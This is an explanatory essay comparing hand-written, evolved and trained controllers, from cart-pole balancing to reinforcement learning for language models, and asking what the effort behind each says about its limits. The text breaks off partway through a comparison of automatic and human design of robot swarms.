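# Hand-written, evolved and trained controllers, and what the effort behind them says about their limits

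## Controllers and three ways of producing them

A controller is a rule, program or network that maps what a system observes to what it does next. A simple example is a thermostat, which compares a room's temperature with a setting and switches the heating on or off. The network that steers a racing drone is also a controller. Machine-learning researchers usually call a controller a "policy". People produce controllers in three main ways. An engineer can write the rule by hand, an evolutionary search can find it by varying and selecting candidates, or a training procedure can adjust the numbers inside a network step by step. These methods use different resources, so it is hard to say how much effort a controller took, and harder to tell whether that effort is evidence about what the controller can and cannot do.

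Most controllers work inside a feedback loop. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of a wiki that accompanies a control textbook, defines feedback as two or more dynamical systems influencing each other, and describes the basic cycle as sensing, computation and actuation. A system is "closed loop" when this cycle is complete and "open loop" when something breaks it. Feedback lets a machine correct its errors even when its own properties drift, but a badly chosen control rule can make a stable system unstable and can feed sensor noise into the motion.

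Balancing a pole on a cart is the standard small example. Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* describes a version in which the pole stands on an unpowered joint on top of a cart that runs on a frictionless track. In each cycle, called an environment step, the controller receives four measurements (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity) and pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. The trial ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the middle, or 500 steps have passed. A complete trial that yields a score is an evaluation. The simulator gives a reward of 1 for every step, and the sum of the rewards over a trial is the return, so a perfect controller gets a return of 500.

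### Writing the rule by hand

An engineer starts from the mechanics. In a set of lecture notes, Tedrake (2009), in *The Acrobot and Cart-Pole*, derives the equations of motion and then linearises them, which means replacing the sines and cosines by straight-line approximations that hold near the balance point. Let x be the cart's position, φ the pole's lean to the right in radians, f the force on the cart (positive to the right), M the mass of the cart, m the mass of the pole, treated as a point at height l, and g gravity. One prime stands for a rate of change and two for an acceleration. Close to upright, the equations reduce to:

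x″ = (f − m g φ) / M

φ″ = ((M + m) g φ − f) / (M l)

The second line holds the whole difficulty. Gravity makes the lean grow in proportion to itself, and a push towards the side of the lean works against it. OCaml's *package fehu*, a port of the Farama simulator, lists a cart of mass 1, a pole of mass 0.1 whose midpoint is 0.5 above the joint, and gravity of 9.8. With those numbers, read as kilograms and metres, the second equation becomes φ″ = 21.6φ − 2f. If nothing pushes the cart, a fall that is under way doubles the lean about every 0.15 seconds. (A real rod falls somewhat more slowly than a point mass at its midpoint, so the model is slightly wrong before anyone builds anything.)

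The simplest remedy is to push in proportion to the lean and to how fast the lean is growing: f = aφ + bφ′. Substituting this gives φ″ = −(2a − 21.6)φ − 2bφ′, which is the equation of a damped spring if a > 10.8 and b > 0. This method is called proportional-derivative control. The proportional term supplies the restoring push, and the derivative term corrects for where the error is heading. Adding a third term, which accumulates past error and removes any lasting offset, gives the PID controller used throughout industry.

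Proportional-derivative control of the angle alone keeps the pole up and lets the cart roll off the end of the track. A complete rule therefore uses all four measurements:

f = k₁x + k₂x′ + k₃φ + k₄φ′

The four constants are the gains. One way to set them is to choose how quickly disturbances should die out and solve for the gains that produce that decay. For every component of a disturbance to fade at the rate e^(−2t), the equations above give gains of roughly 0.8, 1.6, 23.2 and 4.8. The signs of the first two are counterintuitive, because they make the rule push the cart further right when it is already to the right of the middle. That push tips the pole to the left, and the correction for the tipping pole then carries the cart back. Tedrake observes the same thing in the full solution, where the system often has to move violently away from its goal to reach it.

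The other common way is the linear quadratic regulator, or LQR. The designer writes down a cost function, the integral over time of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where x is now the list of all four measurements and u is the push. Q sets the penalty on each kind of error, and R sets the penalty on force. A standard calculation then gives the gains that minimise the cost function. Matlab does this in one line, K = lqr(A,B,Q,R), and Tedrake remarks that a student can use it without understanding the derivation. The result is optimal only for the linearised equations, and other linear rules may recover from a wider range of starting positions. In the version with a push of fixed size, the controller can use just the sign of the sum, pushing right if it is positive and left if it is negative, and then only the ratios between the four gains matter.

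Model predictive control keeps using the equations while the machine runs. At each step the controller predicts how the system would respond to different sequences of actions, finds the sequence that minimizes an objective function, applies only its first action, and repeats the calculation at the next step with fresh measurements. Schwenzer, Ay and colleagues (2021), in *Review on model predictive control*, define the objective as the summed gap between desired and predicted output over a fixed horizon, with upper and lower limits on actions and outputs. In the pole problem, the ends of the track and the maximum force can be written directly as such limits, which the linear rule cannot include. The method shifts the designer's work from the control law to the model, and it requires more computation than classical control. Early users in the petrochemical industry had time for this because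 their controllers acted at intervals of hours. A controller has much less time in a pole simulator that advances 0.02 seconds per step.

Hand-written controllers now include explicit controllers produced by coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise programs by themselves.

### Evolving the rule

A designer can evolve a controller without writing equations of motion, as long as somebody has supplied a simulator or a machine to test candidates on. Meeden and Kumar (1998), in *Trends in Evolutionary Robotics*, describe the general procedure. It starts with a random population, scores every member, selects parents in favour of the better scores, and recombines and mutates them to make the next population, repeating until the best individual is good enough. For the pole, a candidate can be a list of four weights, one per measurement, and a search might begin with fifty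 random lists. Each list controls the cart for one trial, and its score is the number of steps the pole stayed up. The better lists become parents. A child takes some weights from one parent and some from another, and the search then adds a small random number to each weight. An evolution strategy is a search of this kind that randomly perturbs a plain list of numbers and scores the result.

The score that such a search maximises is its fitness function, which the designer has to choose. *An overview on automatic design of robot controllers for complex tasks* (Matteini, 2015) ranks fitness functions by how much prior knowledge the designer puts into them. Those with the most compare the controller's outputs with known correct outputs, which defines the task almost completely. Those with the least record only success or failure. They leave the search free to find unexpected solutions, but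 they often fail at the start, when every candidate gets the same lowest score and there is no basis for selection. Counting the steps survived avoids this problem in the pole-balancing task, because a controller that lasts 40 steps scores higher than one that lasts 20.

Genetic programming evolves the formula itself. Each candidate is a tree whose leaves are measurements and constants and whose branches are operations such as addition and multiplication. Recombination swaps a branch of one tree for a branch of another, and mutation might change an addition to a multiplication or replace a constant with the cart's velocity. The result could be the familiar weighted sum, a formula that multiplies two measurements together, or one that ignores the cart altogether. This allows far more candidates than lists of four numbers do, and some tasks require them. *Data-efficient Neuroevolution with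 Kernel-Based Surrogate Models* (2018) notes that no linear controller can do the job if the pole starts out hanging down and the controller must first swing it up. A search over four weights would fail at that task however long it ran, because whoever set it up chose a form of controller that cannot do it.

Random guessing is enough to find a controller for plain balancing. *Cartpole*, an exercise for newcomers to reinforcement learning, starts by having the student try 10,000 random settings of the four weights and keep the best. The blog post *simple algoritms for solving cartpole* reports that, on a version capped at 200 steps, guessing took 13.53 trials on average over 1,000 repetitions to find a rule that lasted the full 200. Hill-climbing, which adds a little noise to the current weights and keeps any improvement, needed 7.43 trials when it worked, but more than half of its runs got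 stuck at a starting point where small changes made no difference.

### Training the rule

Gradient-based training uses calculus rather than blind variation to improve a score. It computes the direction in which each weight should change and moves it slightly that way. In supervised learning, every example is labelled with the right answer. Meeden and Kumar describe a network at Carnegie Mellon University that learned to reproduce the correct steering angle for each camera image, as supplied by human drivers. The hand-derived rule above could label pole positions in the same way. Reinforcement learning is for cases where nobody has the right answers. The learner acts, collects rewards, and has to work out from the return which of its actions deserved the credit.

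A policy gradient is one method of doing so. The rule has to become a matter of probability first, so that small changes in the weights cause small changes in behaviour. Let s be the four measurements and w the four weights, and let the controller push right with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w·s)), where w·s is the weighted sum. After a trial, the update is:

w ← w + α Σₜ (Gₜ − V(sₜ)) ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

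Here Gₜ is the return from step t onwards, V(sₜ) an estimate of the average return from that state, π(aₜ|sₜ) the probability that the controller gave to the action it took, ∇ the gradient with respect to the weights, and α a small step size. The update makes an action more likely in similar states if it led to a better result than usual from that state, and less likely if it led to a worse one. In an example from the blog post, an action that returned 150 from a state that averages 60 gets a much bigger boost than one that returned 70 from a state that averages 65. With only two actions, the gradient equals (1 − p)s after a push to the right and −ps after a push to the left.

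In the same post, the policy gradient was much slower than guessing on this task, partly because it must learn the averages V before it can judge any action. The policy gradient should do better than guessing when there are thousands of weights and a random change almost never helps. It is unclear how far this holds, since random search has rivalled reinforcement learning on harder problems than this one.

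### Published trial counts

In *Accelerated Neural Evolution through Cooperatively Coevolved Synapses*, Gomez, Schmidhuber and Miikkulainen (2008) ran or collected results for about fifteen methods on pole balancing. Their controllers were mostly neural networks that applied a continuously variable force. A task counted as solved once the pole had stayed up for 100,000 steps, over half an hour of simulated time. In the harder version, the cart carries two poles of different lengths. The table gives a selection of results for controllers that received all positions and velocities.

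| Method | How it works | One pole: trials | One pole: processor seconds | Two poles: trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSyNE | Evolves each network weight in its own subpopulation | 98 | 1 | 954 |
| Random guessing | Draws all network weights at random | 199 | 2 | 474,329 |
| CMA-ES | Evolution strategy that adapts its own mutations | 283 | not given | 895 |
| NEAT | Evolves weights and wiring together | 743 | 7 | 3,600 |
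| SARSA-CABA | Learns the value of actions, stored as remembered cases | 965 | 1,713 | unsolved after 12 hours |
| Q-MLP | Learns the value of actions with a network | 2,056 | 53 | 10,582 |
| Policy gradient | Shifts action probabilities along the gradient | 28,779 | 1,163 | not given |
| Adaptive heuristic critic | Trains an action network and a value network together | 189,500 | 95 | not given |

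In the one-pole task, random guessing beat every method except CoSyNE, which Gomez and colleagues had invented themselves. They attributed this to the task, in which so much of the search space consists of working controllers that guessing is enough, and they hoped researchers would stop using it to evaluate learning systems. With two poles, guessing needed nearly half a million trials, while Q-MLP, a gradient-trained method that had done poorly with one pole, needed about 10,600. The comparison includes only one figure for genetic programming, from the task with two poles and no velocity measurements, where a method that evolves programs for building networks took 840,000 trials in a single run.

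The numbers in the table are too old to rank evolution against gradient training today, since the experiments ran on a 1.5 GHz processor and the adaptive heuristic critic dates from the 1980s. Counts also can't be compared across versions of the task. Random guessing took 199 trials here and 13.53 in the blog post, which used four weights, a fixed push and a much shorter trial. The point of failure varies too. *Policy Gradient on cartpole* (Adib Yaghmaie, 2021) ends the trial at 15 degrees of lean instead of 12.

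More recent comparisons often fix the budget in advance. *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026) gives evolution and PPO, a widely used descendant of the policy gradient, the same ten million environment steps on the cart-pole. For the evolutionary runs, that means 10,000 trials of up to 1,000 steps each. This is fairer than comparing the steps each method happened to use, but the budget is only what the experimenters allowed, and on a task this easy it can be a hundred times what a method needs.

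### From the simulator to a physical cart

Nearly all these trials took place in simulation because trials on physical robots are slow. Meeden and Kumar estimate that if each action takes a physical robot a second and each evaluation takes hundreds of actions, one generation can last an hour and a whole run several days. In one experiment they describe, a small wheeled robot evolved to return to its charger over ten days of continuous running. Simulation avoids this delay but introduces the reality gap, the loss of performance when a controller made in simulation moves to the physical world.

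Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025), in *NFQ2.0*, trained a network to swing up and then balance the pole of a physical cart-pole built from standard industrial parts. They used Q-learning, which estimates the future penalty for each possible action and picks the action with the lowest. In their simulator a push takes effect at once, but on the real machine a command takes about 100 milliseconds, or two full control cycles, to show up in the measurements, because the signal passes through a chain of components that each run on their own clock. On the textbook pole above, a fall already under way grows by more than half in that time. The current measurements also don't reflect commands still on their way, so they are not enough to predict what comes next. Lange and colleagues therefore gave the network the last six states and actions as input. They trained on the machine itself, so they did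 not have to transfer a controller from simulation, but a controller trained in their delay-free simulator would have faced the delay for the first time on the real machine.

In domain randomisation, a common defence, the designer draws the simulator's masses, lengths, friction or delays from a range during training so that the controller cannot depend on one exact set of values. *Towards the Neuroevolution of Low-level Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) uses a simpler method, with a fixed set of values instead of random draws. Its controllers evolved on poles of size 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and were then tested on sizes 0.4 and 0.6. Testing on new sizes matters because competence means success at a stated task under conditions that played no part in producing the controller. Both test sizes lie between training sizes, though, so the test is mild. Using several poles also required more computation,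 since every candidate had to balance each of the three poles three times, when one attempt might have been enough.

### Four columns of effort

An account of what a controller cost needs four columns. Design effort is the human work, including the choice of building blocks, simulator and score. Search effort is the number of trials or environment steps spent on finding the controller automatically. Computing power is the processing that the search or the calculation consumed. Inherited knowledge is whatever somebody paid for earlier and the present project reuses without counting it, such as a textbook method, a software library or a pretrained language model. The pole-balancing controllers fill the columns like this:

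| Controller | Design effort | Search effort | Computing power | Inherited knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear rule from LQR | Equations of motion, linearisation, cost weights | No trials | Negligible | Mechanics, regulator theory, Matlab's solver |
| Four weights by guessing | Form of the rule, range of the weights, score | 13.53 trials on average | Very small | The simulator |
| CoSyNE network, one pole | Network layout, mutation settings, score | 98 trials on average | 1 processor second | Earlier work on evolving networks |
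| NFQ2.0 on the physical cart | Cost function, six-step history, network size, safety margins | Usually 70 to 120 training episodes | One industrial computer without a graphics processor | Two decades of neural-network practice |

The figures in each row can't be added up, as two pole-balancing methods from the comparison by Gomez and colleagues show. The adaptive heuristic critic used 189,500 trials and 95 seconds of processor time, while SARSA-CABA used 965 trials and 1,713 seconds. Which took less effort depends on how much a trial counts for. If each trial counts for less than about nine thousandths of a processor second on top of the computing already counted, the critic took less effort; above that, SARSA-CABA did. On a physical cart at 20 seconds per trial, the length of a full episode in the experiment by Lange and colleagues, the critic would need 44 days and SARSA-CABA less than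 six hours.

Design choices also affect how much search is needed. To balance two poles without velocity measurements, CoSyNE needed 1,249 trials with the plain score. It needed 3,416, nearly three times as many, with a more elaborate score that earlier researchers had designed to rule out controllers that merely swing the poles back and forth. The number of episodes needed on the physical cart, 70 to 120, likewise depends on choices that Lange and colleagues describe at length, from the size of the network to the relative penalty for hitting the end of the track. The original 2005 version of their algorithm used the same core procedure, and its users still had to tune it heavily and pick out the good controllers by hand.

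The effort behind inherited knowledge cannot be counted. The LQR rule needed no trials because generations of engineers had already worked out the theory and somebody had programmed the solver. The linear rule took more effort than any other controller in the table if all of that work is counted, and almost none if it is left out. Thousands of other machines use the same theory, and there is no agreed way to work out one pole's share.

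## Why effort might reveal limits

The different kinds of effort behind a controller don't add up to one number, but people still draw conclusions from them about what the controller can do. Three of these inferences rest on different premises. The source inference goes from "nobody designed, selected or trained for this ability" to "the controller lacks it", as when people say that a network can't do something because nobody trained it to. The difficulty inference goes from "this ability took great effort to produce" to "this ability is inherently hard", as when people say that movement must be harder than logic because evolution took longer to produce it. The ceiling inference goes from a route's scarcest input to an upper limit on what the route can produce, as when people say that a method which gets one score per trial can't learn anything complicated.

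### Abilities nobody asked for

The source inference needs two premises. The first is that every ability of a controller comes from design, selection or training that aimed at that ability. The second is that no such process aimed at the ability in question.

The idea is older than electronic computers. Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's unfinished mechanical computer, had no pretensions to originate anything and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, notes that her sentence does not contain the word "only", though people usually repeat it as the claim that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do.

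The best support for the inference is that working controllers are rare. In the trials by Gomez and colleagues, only about 1 random network in 474,000 could balance two poles, so an unselected network almost certainly lacks this ability. That conclusion is less safe for the one-pole task, where about 1 network in 199 worked without any training.

In his first reply to Lovelace's objection, Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that the machines of her time gave her no reason to believe a machine could learn, but he thought those machines might have been able to learn anyway. The Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any digital machine that learns.

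His other reply was that machines often surprised him, largely because he had been hasty in working out what they would do. He blamed the opposing view on the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact also sees at once everything that follows from it. Elsewhere in the paper he described a program he had written for the Manchester computer, which used only 1,000 units of storage and answered one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict the reply to an untried number.

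Surprise is weak evidence of ability, since an unpredictable program can be useless. But Turing's reply still weakens the first premise, because the rule a designer chooses has consequences the designer never considered, and some of them may be useful.

The linear rule for the pole, for example, has four gains designed for a pole whose mass sits at a height of 0.5. With the same gains and masses, the rule still brings the pole back to upright in the linearised equations at any height up to about 1.5, three times the original, but it fails at a height of 2. The rule wasn't designed for longer poles, but it can balance some of them because longer and shorter poles obey nearly the same equations. That gives no reason to expect the same four gains to fly a drone. The source inference is therefore weak for abilities that share a mechanism with something the designer aimed at, and much stronger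 for other abilities.

Training makes the second premise harder to check as well. Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it. Someone who knows only the score used in training doesn't know which intermediate skills the training rewarded.

### Time spent and difficulty

The difficulty inference uses the effort a search took as a measure of how hard the problem was. Its premises are that a search takes longer on a harder problem and that some search took far longer on one ability than on another. The usual version adds the premise that what was hard for that search will be hard for engineers.

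The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave the best-known example in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). Single-celled life appeared roughly 3.5 billion years ago, the first vertebrates about 550 million years ago, humans in something like their present form about 2.5 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. Because perception and movement took most of that time to evolve, Brooks concluded that they are the hard part, and that language, expert knowledge and reasoning are fairly simple once a creature can sense its surroundings and move about in them well enough to survive. He thought robotics should therefore start with perception and movement.

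In simple cases, the time a search takes is a sound measure of its difficulty. If every trial has the same small chance r of success, the search takes 1/r trials on average, so the number of trials directly estimates how rare solutions are. This estimate becomes unreliable when we see only the searches that succeeded.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examine an argument that draws the opposite conclusion from the same evolutionary record, that producing human intelligence can't be extremely hard because blind evolution did it. They imagine that intelligence evolves on only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life. Everyone able to ask the question would still live on a planet where it had evolved. Because of this observation selection effect, we can't tell from our existence alone whether the path to intelligence was easy or absurdly lucky. The effect also distorts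 the evolutionary timing that Brooks relied on.

An example from the economist Robin Hanson illustrates the timing problem. Somebody has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, with expected times of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. We hear about the attempt only if all five locks open within the hour. In one success, the times were 0.00491, 0.0865, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easy locks stand out, but the three hard ones look alike even though one is a hundred times harder than another, and a lock with an expected time of a million years would look the same.

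Let λ be the chance per hour of opening a hard lock. The probability density of opening it at time t is λe^(−λt), which stays almost exactly λ throughout the first hour if 1/λ is much longer than an hour. Among the attempts that succeed within that hour, the lock is therefore about equally likely to open at any moment, whatever the value of λ. When n hard steps must be completed in sequence within a time T, successful runs spend on average about T/(n + 1) on each step, however hard it is, and have about the same amount of time left at the end.

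This undermines only part of Brooks's argument. A billion years spent on one step doesn't show that it was harder than another step that took as long. But only a limited number of hard steps can fit into a short interval, and Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one has occurred in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor. So human reasoning could have needed one very unlikely step in that period, of any difficulty, but not a long series of them.

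Abilities that evolved more than once are better evidence, because the selection effect only guarantees that each necessary step occurred once, in our own line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses still evolved memory, visual communication and tool use, and crows and elephants separately developed impressive intelligence. Eyes have appeared in many lineages, although all of them use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. Human-level reasoning has appeared only once. By this measure, seeing and acting look easier than reasoning, at least for animals that already have nerves. Brooks ranked them in the opposite order. However, humans may have prevented a second case of human-level reasoning by occupying the niche first. Nervous systems also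 evolved only once, so some of the difficulty Brooks had in mind could lie in that step.

How much the selection effect matters also depends on an unsettled question in probability theory. Under the self-sampling assumption, observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers of their kind, and the objection applies in full. The self-indication assumption adds that observers should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. In the example above, that would multiply the odds in favour of easy intelligence by 10^1000, enough to overwhelm almost any biological evidence. Shulman and Bostrom present both assumptions and don't choose between them.

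Even a perfect measurement of evolution's difficulties would not automatically apply to engineers. Natural selection wasn't directed at intelligence, and much of it shaped other traits, such as those involved in the contest between immune systems and parasites. An engineer who runs a computer on mains electricity doesn't have to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell.

Published trial counts have the same selection problem on a smaller scale. More than half of the hill-climbing runs on the cart-pole got stuck, and the published average left them out, so it is a poor measure of how hard the task is for that method. If an experimenter stops every run at a fixed budget and averages only the successes, the average for a nearly impossible task can be the same as for a moderately hard one.

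### How much a selection can reveal

The ceiling inference is the most mathematical of these arguments. It assumes that a controller needs a certain amount of some input, often information, that each trial supplies only a limited amount of it, and that the budget doesn't allow enough trials. If all three assumptions are true, the route can't produce the controller.

Turing gave an early version of this argument. He wrote that if a teacher can communicate with a pupil only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments applied. His example was a child who could discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" only by playing Twenty Questions and being hit for every "no".

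The same reasoning applies to evolutionary search. A message that can take K different values carries at most log₂ K bits, and it carries that much only if all K values are equally likely. Suppose a search generates N candidates and learns only which one is best. There are N possible answers, so each generation supplies at most log₂ N bits. If it learns the full ranking, there are N! possible orders (N × (N − 1) × … × 1), and the limit is log₂ N!. For a population of 50:

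| What the search learns from 50 trials | Possible answers | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Which candidate is best | 50 | 5.6 bits |
| Which 25 candidates are the better half | about 1.26 × 10¹⁴ | 46.8 bits |
| The complete ranking | about 3.04 × 10⁶⁴ | 214 bits |

These limits imply a minimum number of generations. If the random numbers the search uses are fixed in advance, only the answers can affect its course. After T rounds of picking the best of N, the search can have had at most N^T different histories, so it can end with at most N^T different controllers. If it must be able to reach any of 2^B different controllers depending on the task, then N^T has to be at least 2^B, and T at least B / log₂ N. A network that needs a million bits of task-specific settings would take at least 177,000 generations if each one picks the best of 50, or about 4,700 if each one ranks all 50. Shulman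 and Bostrom mention similar limits that the physicist David MacKay calculated for natural selection.

The objection is that B is usually much smaller than the size of the controller. A network may have thousands of weights, but if many settings of them work, the search doesn't have to find a particular one. When 1 candidate in 474,000 is good enough, as for random networks on the two-pole task, the search has to supply only about 19 bits. Four generations of picking the best of 50 could do that in principle. The evolution strategy CMA-ES took 895 trials, equal to about 18 such generations, so information was probably not what limited it. Applying the limit requires knowing how rare good controllers are, and for most tasks nobody knows that before solving them. Exceptions include learning parity (whether a string contains an odd number of ones), where theorists have proved limits for a wide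 class of methods.

### The cost of searching without a gradient

Another limit comes from the number of weights. In *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions* (2017), Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny proved that methods that compare scores at nearby points instead of computing a gradient usually need at most n times as many steps as ordinary gradient methods, where n is the number of parameters.

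The factor of n appears in a simplified version of the calculation. Let J be the error to reduce and g its gradient with respect to n weights. The search draws a random direction u, with each component from a standard normal distribution, and measures the slope along it, which is g·u, by comparing two nearby scores. It then moves the weights by −h(g·u)u, where h is the step size. On average (g·u)u equals g, so the search moves in the right direction. But most of any single random step points sideways, and the average squared length of (g·u)u is (n + 2)|g|². If the curvature of J is at most L in every direction, the average improvement per step is at least:

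h|g|² − ½Lh²(n + 2)|g|²

The best choice is h = 1/(L(n + 2)), which guarantees an average improvement of |g|²/(2L(n + 2)). A step along the true gradient guarantees |g|²/(2L), so the random search needs about n + 2 times as many steps. This factor is 6 for the four weights of the pole-balancing rule, which hardly matters when a trial takes almost no computation, but it is about a million for a network with a million weights.

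Evolution strategies have trained networks with millions of weights, even though by this calculation gradient-free search should be hopeless on large networks. One explanation is that the calculation assumes the worst case, in which J curves equally strongly in all n directions. If J curves in only ten of a million directions, the same calculation gives a factor of 12. The difficulty depends on how many directions affect the score, which is at most the number of weights. The search can also test many directions at once on separate machines, which saves time but doesn't reduce the number of trials.

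### One bit per episode

Turing's point about rewards reappeared in 2025 in arguments about language models. Developers first pretrain these models to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. They then often use reinforcement learning, where the model writes a long answer and gets a reward at the end, for example 1 if the answer to a maths problem is right and 0 if wrong.

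*LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines, argues that the information in a supervised example grows with the number of tokens, because every token has a right answer, while a reinforcement-learning episode supplies a constant amount, however long it is. When an episode has thousands of tokens, reinforcement learning therefore supplies about a thousand times less information per token. In one experiment, the company trained a model on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, which comes to about 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. By the same count, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero received 5.3 million bits from 5.3 million training episodes.

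A right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit of information per episode on average. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which reaches 1 only when p is one half. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, a success provides about 10 bits, but successes are so rare that the average is about 0.011 bits.

For comparison, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* assumes GPT-4 has about 10¹² parameters, or 3 × 10¹³ bits of storage, and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens of text, which gives around 3 bits of storage per token. That storage is more than five million times the 5.3 million bits of the DeepSeek run. The ratio only gives an idea of the scale, because the models are different and storage capacity isn't the same as information learned.

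If reinforcement learning supplies so little information, a small number of adjustable weights should be enough to hold it. Thinking Machines also tested this prediction by freezing an 8-billion-parameter model and training only an add-on with 3 million parameters. On maths tasks, this worked as well as training the full model. The result fits the information limit, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that the model could already nearly solve the problems and needed only a small change.

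*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) accepts the bit count and asks why the method still works so well. Reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten training steps. Supervised training on the model's own successful answers provides many more bits but works less well, the opposite of what the bit count alone would predict. The essay's explanation, which it calls speculative, is that most of the bits in ordinary text concern details of wording that don't matter for the task, while the single bit at the end of an episode concerns exactly what the developer wants.

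The essay still leaves a limit on what rewards can teach. A few well-aimed bits are enough only if the model can already almost do the task, and no realistic number of rewards would teach it a language from scratch. A model that almost never succeeds has almost nothing to learn from, so developers first have to train it on text that resembles the task. Turing had proposed much the same remedy. He thought a pupil needs other, "unemotional" channels, such as instructions in a language, so that it doesn't have to learn everything from rewards. The limit therefore applies to how far training with rewards can move a controller from its starting point. A pretrained model and a network with random weights can get the same number of rewards and end up with very different abilities.

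### No free lunch

A more general argument would limit every search method. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Igel and Toussaint state the theorem compactly in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*.

Let X be a finite set of candidates and Y a finite set of possible scores. A problem is any function f that assigns a score to every candidate, and F is the set of all such functions. An algorithm tests one candidate at a time, never repeats a test, and can use all the scores so far to choose the next candidate. Let Y(f, m, a) be the sequence of the first m scores that algorithm a gets on problem f, and let c be any measure of performance that depends only on this sequence. Then for any two algorithms a and b, any value k, and any m from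 1 to the size of X:

Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, a))) = Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, b)))

Both sums run over every f in F, and δ is 1 if its two arguments are equal and 0 otherwise. The equation means that algorithms a and b reach performance k after m tests on the same number of problems.

If there are four candidate controllers and each either works or fails, there are 16 possible problems. Testing two controllers finds at least one that works on 12 of those problems, whichever two are tested and whatever rule is used to choose the second after seeing the first result. This is because an untested controller works in exactly half of the problems that agree with the results so far, so past scores contain no information about future ones.

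Real tasks aren't drawn evenly from all possible tasks. If they were, a tiny change to one gain of a pole-balancing rule would be as likely to ruin it as a completely new set of gains, and no method could be expected to beat guessing. CMA-ES beat guessing on the two-pole task by a factor of more than 500. Igel and Toussaint describe a sharper version of the theorem, in which all algorithms tie on a smaller set of equally likely problems if and only if shuffling the scores among the candidates always gives a problem in the set. Of the 65,535 non-empty sets that can be made from the 16 problems above, only 31 meet this condition. A set also fails it if neighbouring candidates can never differ in score by the largest possible amount, which is a mild assumption about most physical machines.

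The theorem also applies only to algorithms that treat the problem as a black box. Wolpert and Macready exclude methods that use the internal structure of the problem, so the theorem doesn't cover an engineer who derives a control rule from the equations of motion. It compares algorithms by the number of tests they run and doesn't account for computing time.

The theorem is still relevant to practice. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, says that it was never meant as advice to assume that all problems are equally likely, and that rejecting this assumption doesn't justify any particular algorithm. An algorithm does well when it matches the problems it is used on, and someone has reason to expect a match only if they know something about those problems.

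## Robot swarms designed by people and by automatic search

People can build what they know about a class of problems into a search before it starts. Experiments on robot swarms give some idea of how much this helps. A robot swarm is a group of robots without central control, in which each robot acts only on what it senses nearby. The designer has a goal for the whole group, such as gathering in one place, but the controller runs inside each robot. There is no general method for deriving the controller from the goal, so designers mostly work by trial and error.

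*An Experiment in Automatic Design of Robot Swarms* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2014) compared two automatic methods with human designers on the same robots and tasks. *AutoMoDe-Chocolate* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2015) added a third automatic method. The researchers knew of no earlier controlled comparison between people and automatic methods in this field.

### The robots and the tasks

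The robot was the e-puck, a two-wheeled robot 7 centimetres across. It senses nearby obstacles, light, the shade of the floor, and the distance and direction of other robots within 70 centimetres. Every tenth of a second, the controller reads these measurements and sets the speed of each wheel. Twenty e-pucks had two minutes for each task in a twelve-sided arena of 4.91 square metres.

Five doctoral students with about two years' experience in swarm robotics each invented a task and its score. They didn't know which methods the study would compare. They knew vaguely that one existing method assembled ready-made modules, but not what the modules were. Each student then solved one colleague's task by programming freely and another's with the modules. In an online supplement, Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2014) defended choosing students by noting that doctoral students had programmed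 the robots in 72 of their laboratory's 78 swarm articles from the previous five years.

In one task, the robots had to gather in a shelter with one open side. The score was the number of robots inside, counted every tenth of a second and added up, so 20 robots that stayed inside for the full two minutes would have scored 24,000.

### Two human methods and two automatic ones

The free programmers wrote C++ code with any structure they liked. They could use the internet and their own earlier programs, and they could watch their swarm in a simulator that also computed the score.

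The module users had twelve ready-made parts. Six are behaviours: explore, stop, approach the light, avoid the light, approach other robots, and avoid other robots. The other six are conditions for changing behaviour, which concern the colour of the floor (black, grey or white), the number of neighbours (many or few), and chance. The designer joins these parts into a finite-state machine, a diagram of behaviours linked by conditions. It can have at most four behaviours, with at most four exits from each. In one example, a robot approaches its neighbours until it reaches a black floor and then stops. At each step it has a 25% chance of setting off again, so it rests for 0.4 seconds on average.

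The automatic method Vanilla searches the same set of machines. Its algorithm, F-Race, draws candidates at random and tests them from a series of starting positions. After each round, it uses a statistical test to drop any candidate that does significantly worse than another, so bad candidates use little of the budget. Vanilla never builds new candidates from good ones.

EvoStick evolves a neural network that links 24 inputs directly to the two wheel speeds and has 50 adjustable parameters. Each generation contains 100 networks, and each network gets ten simulated trials. The best 20 survive unchanged, and mutated copies of them fill the other 80 places.

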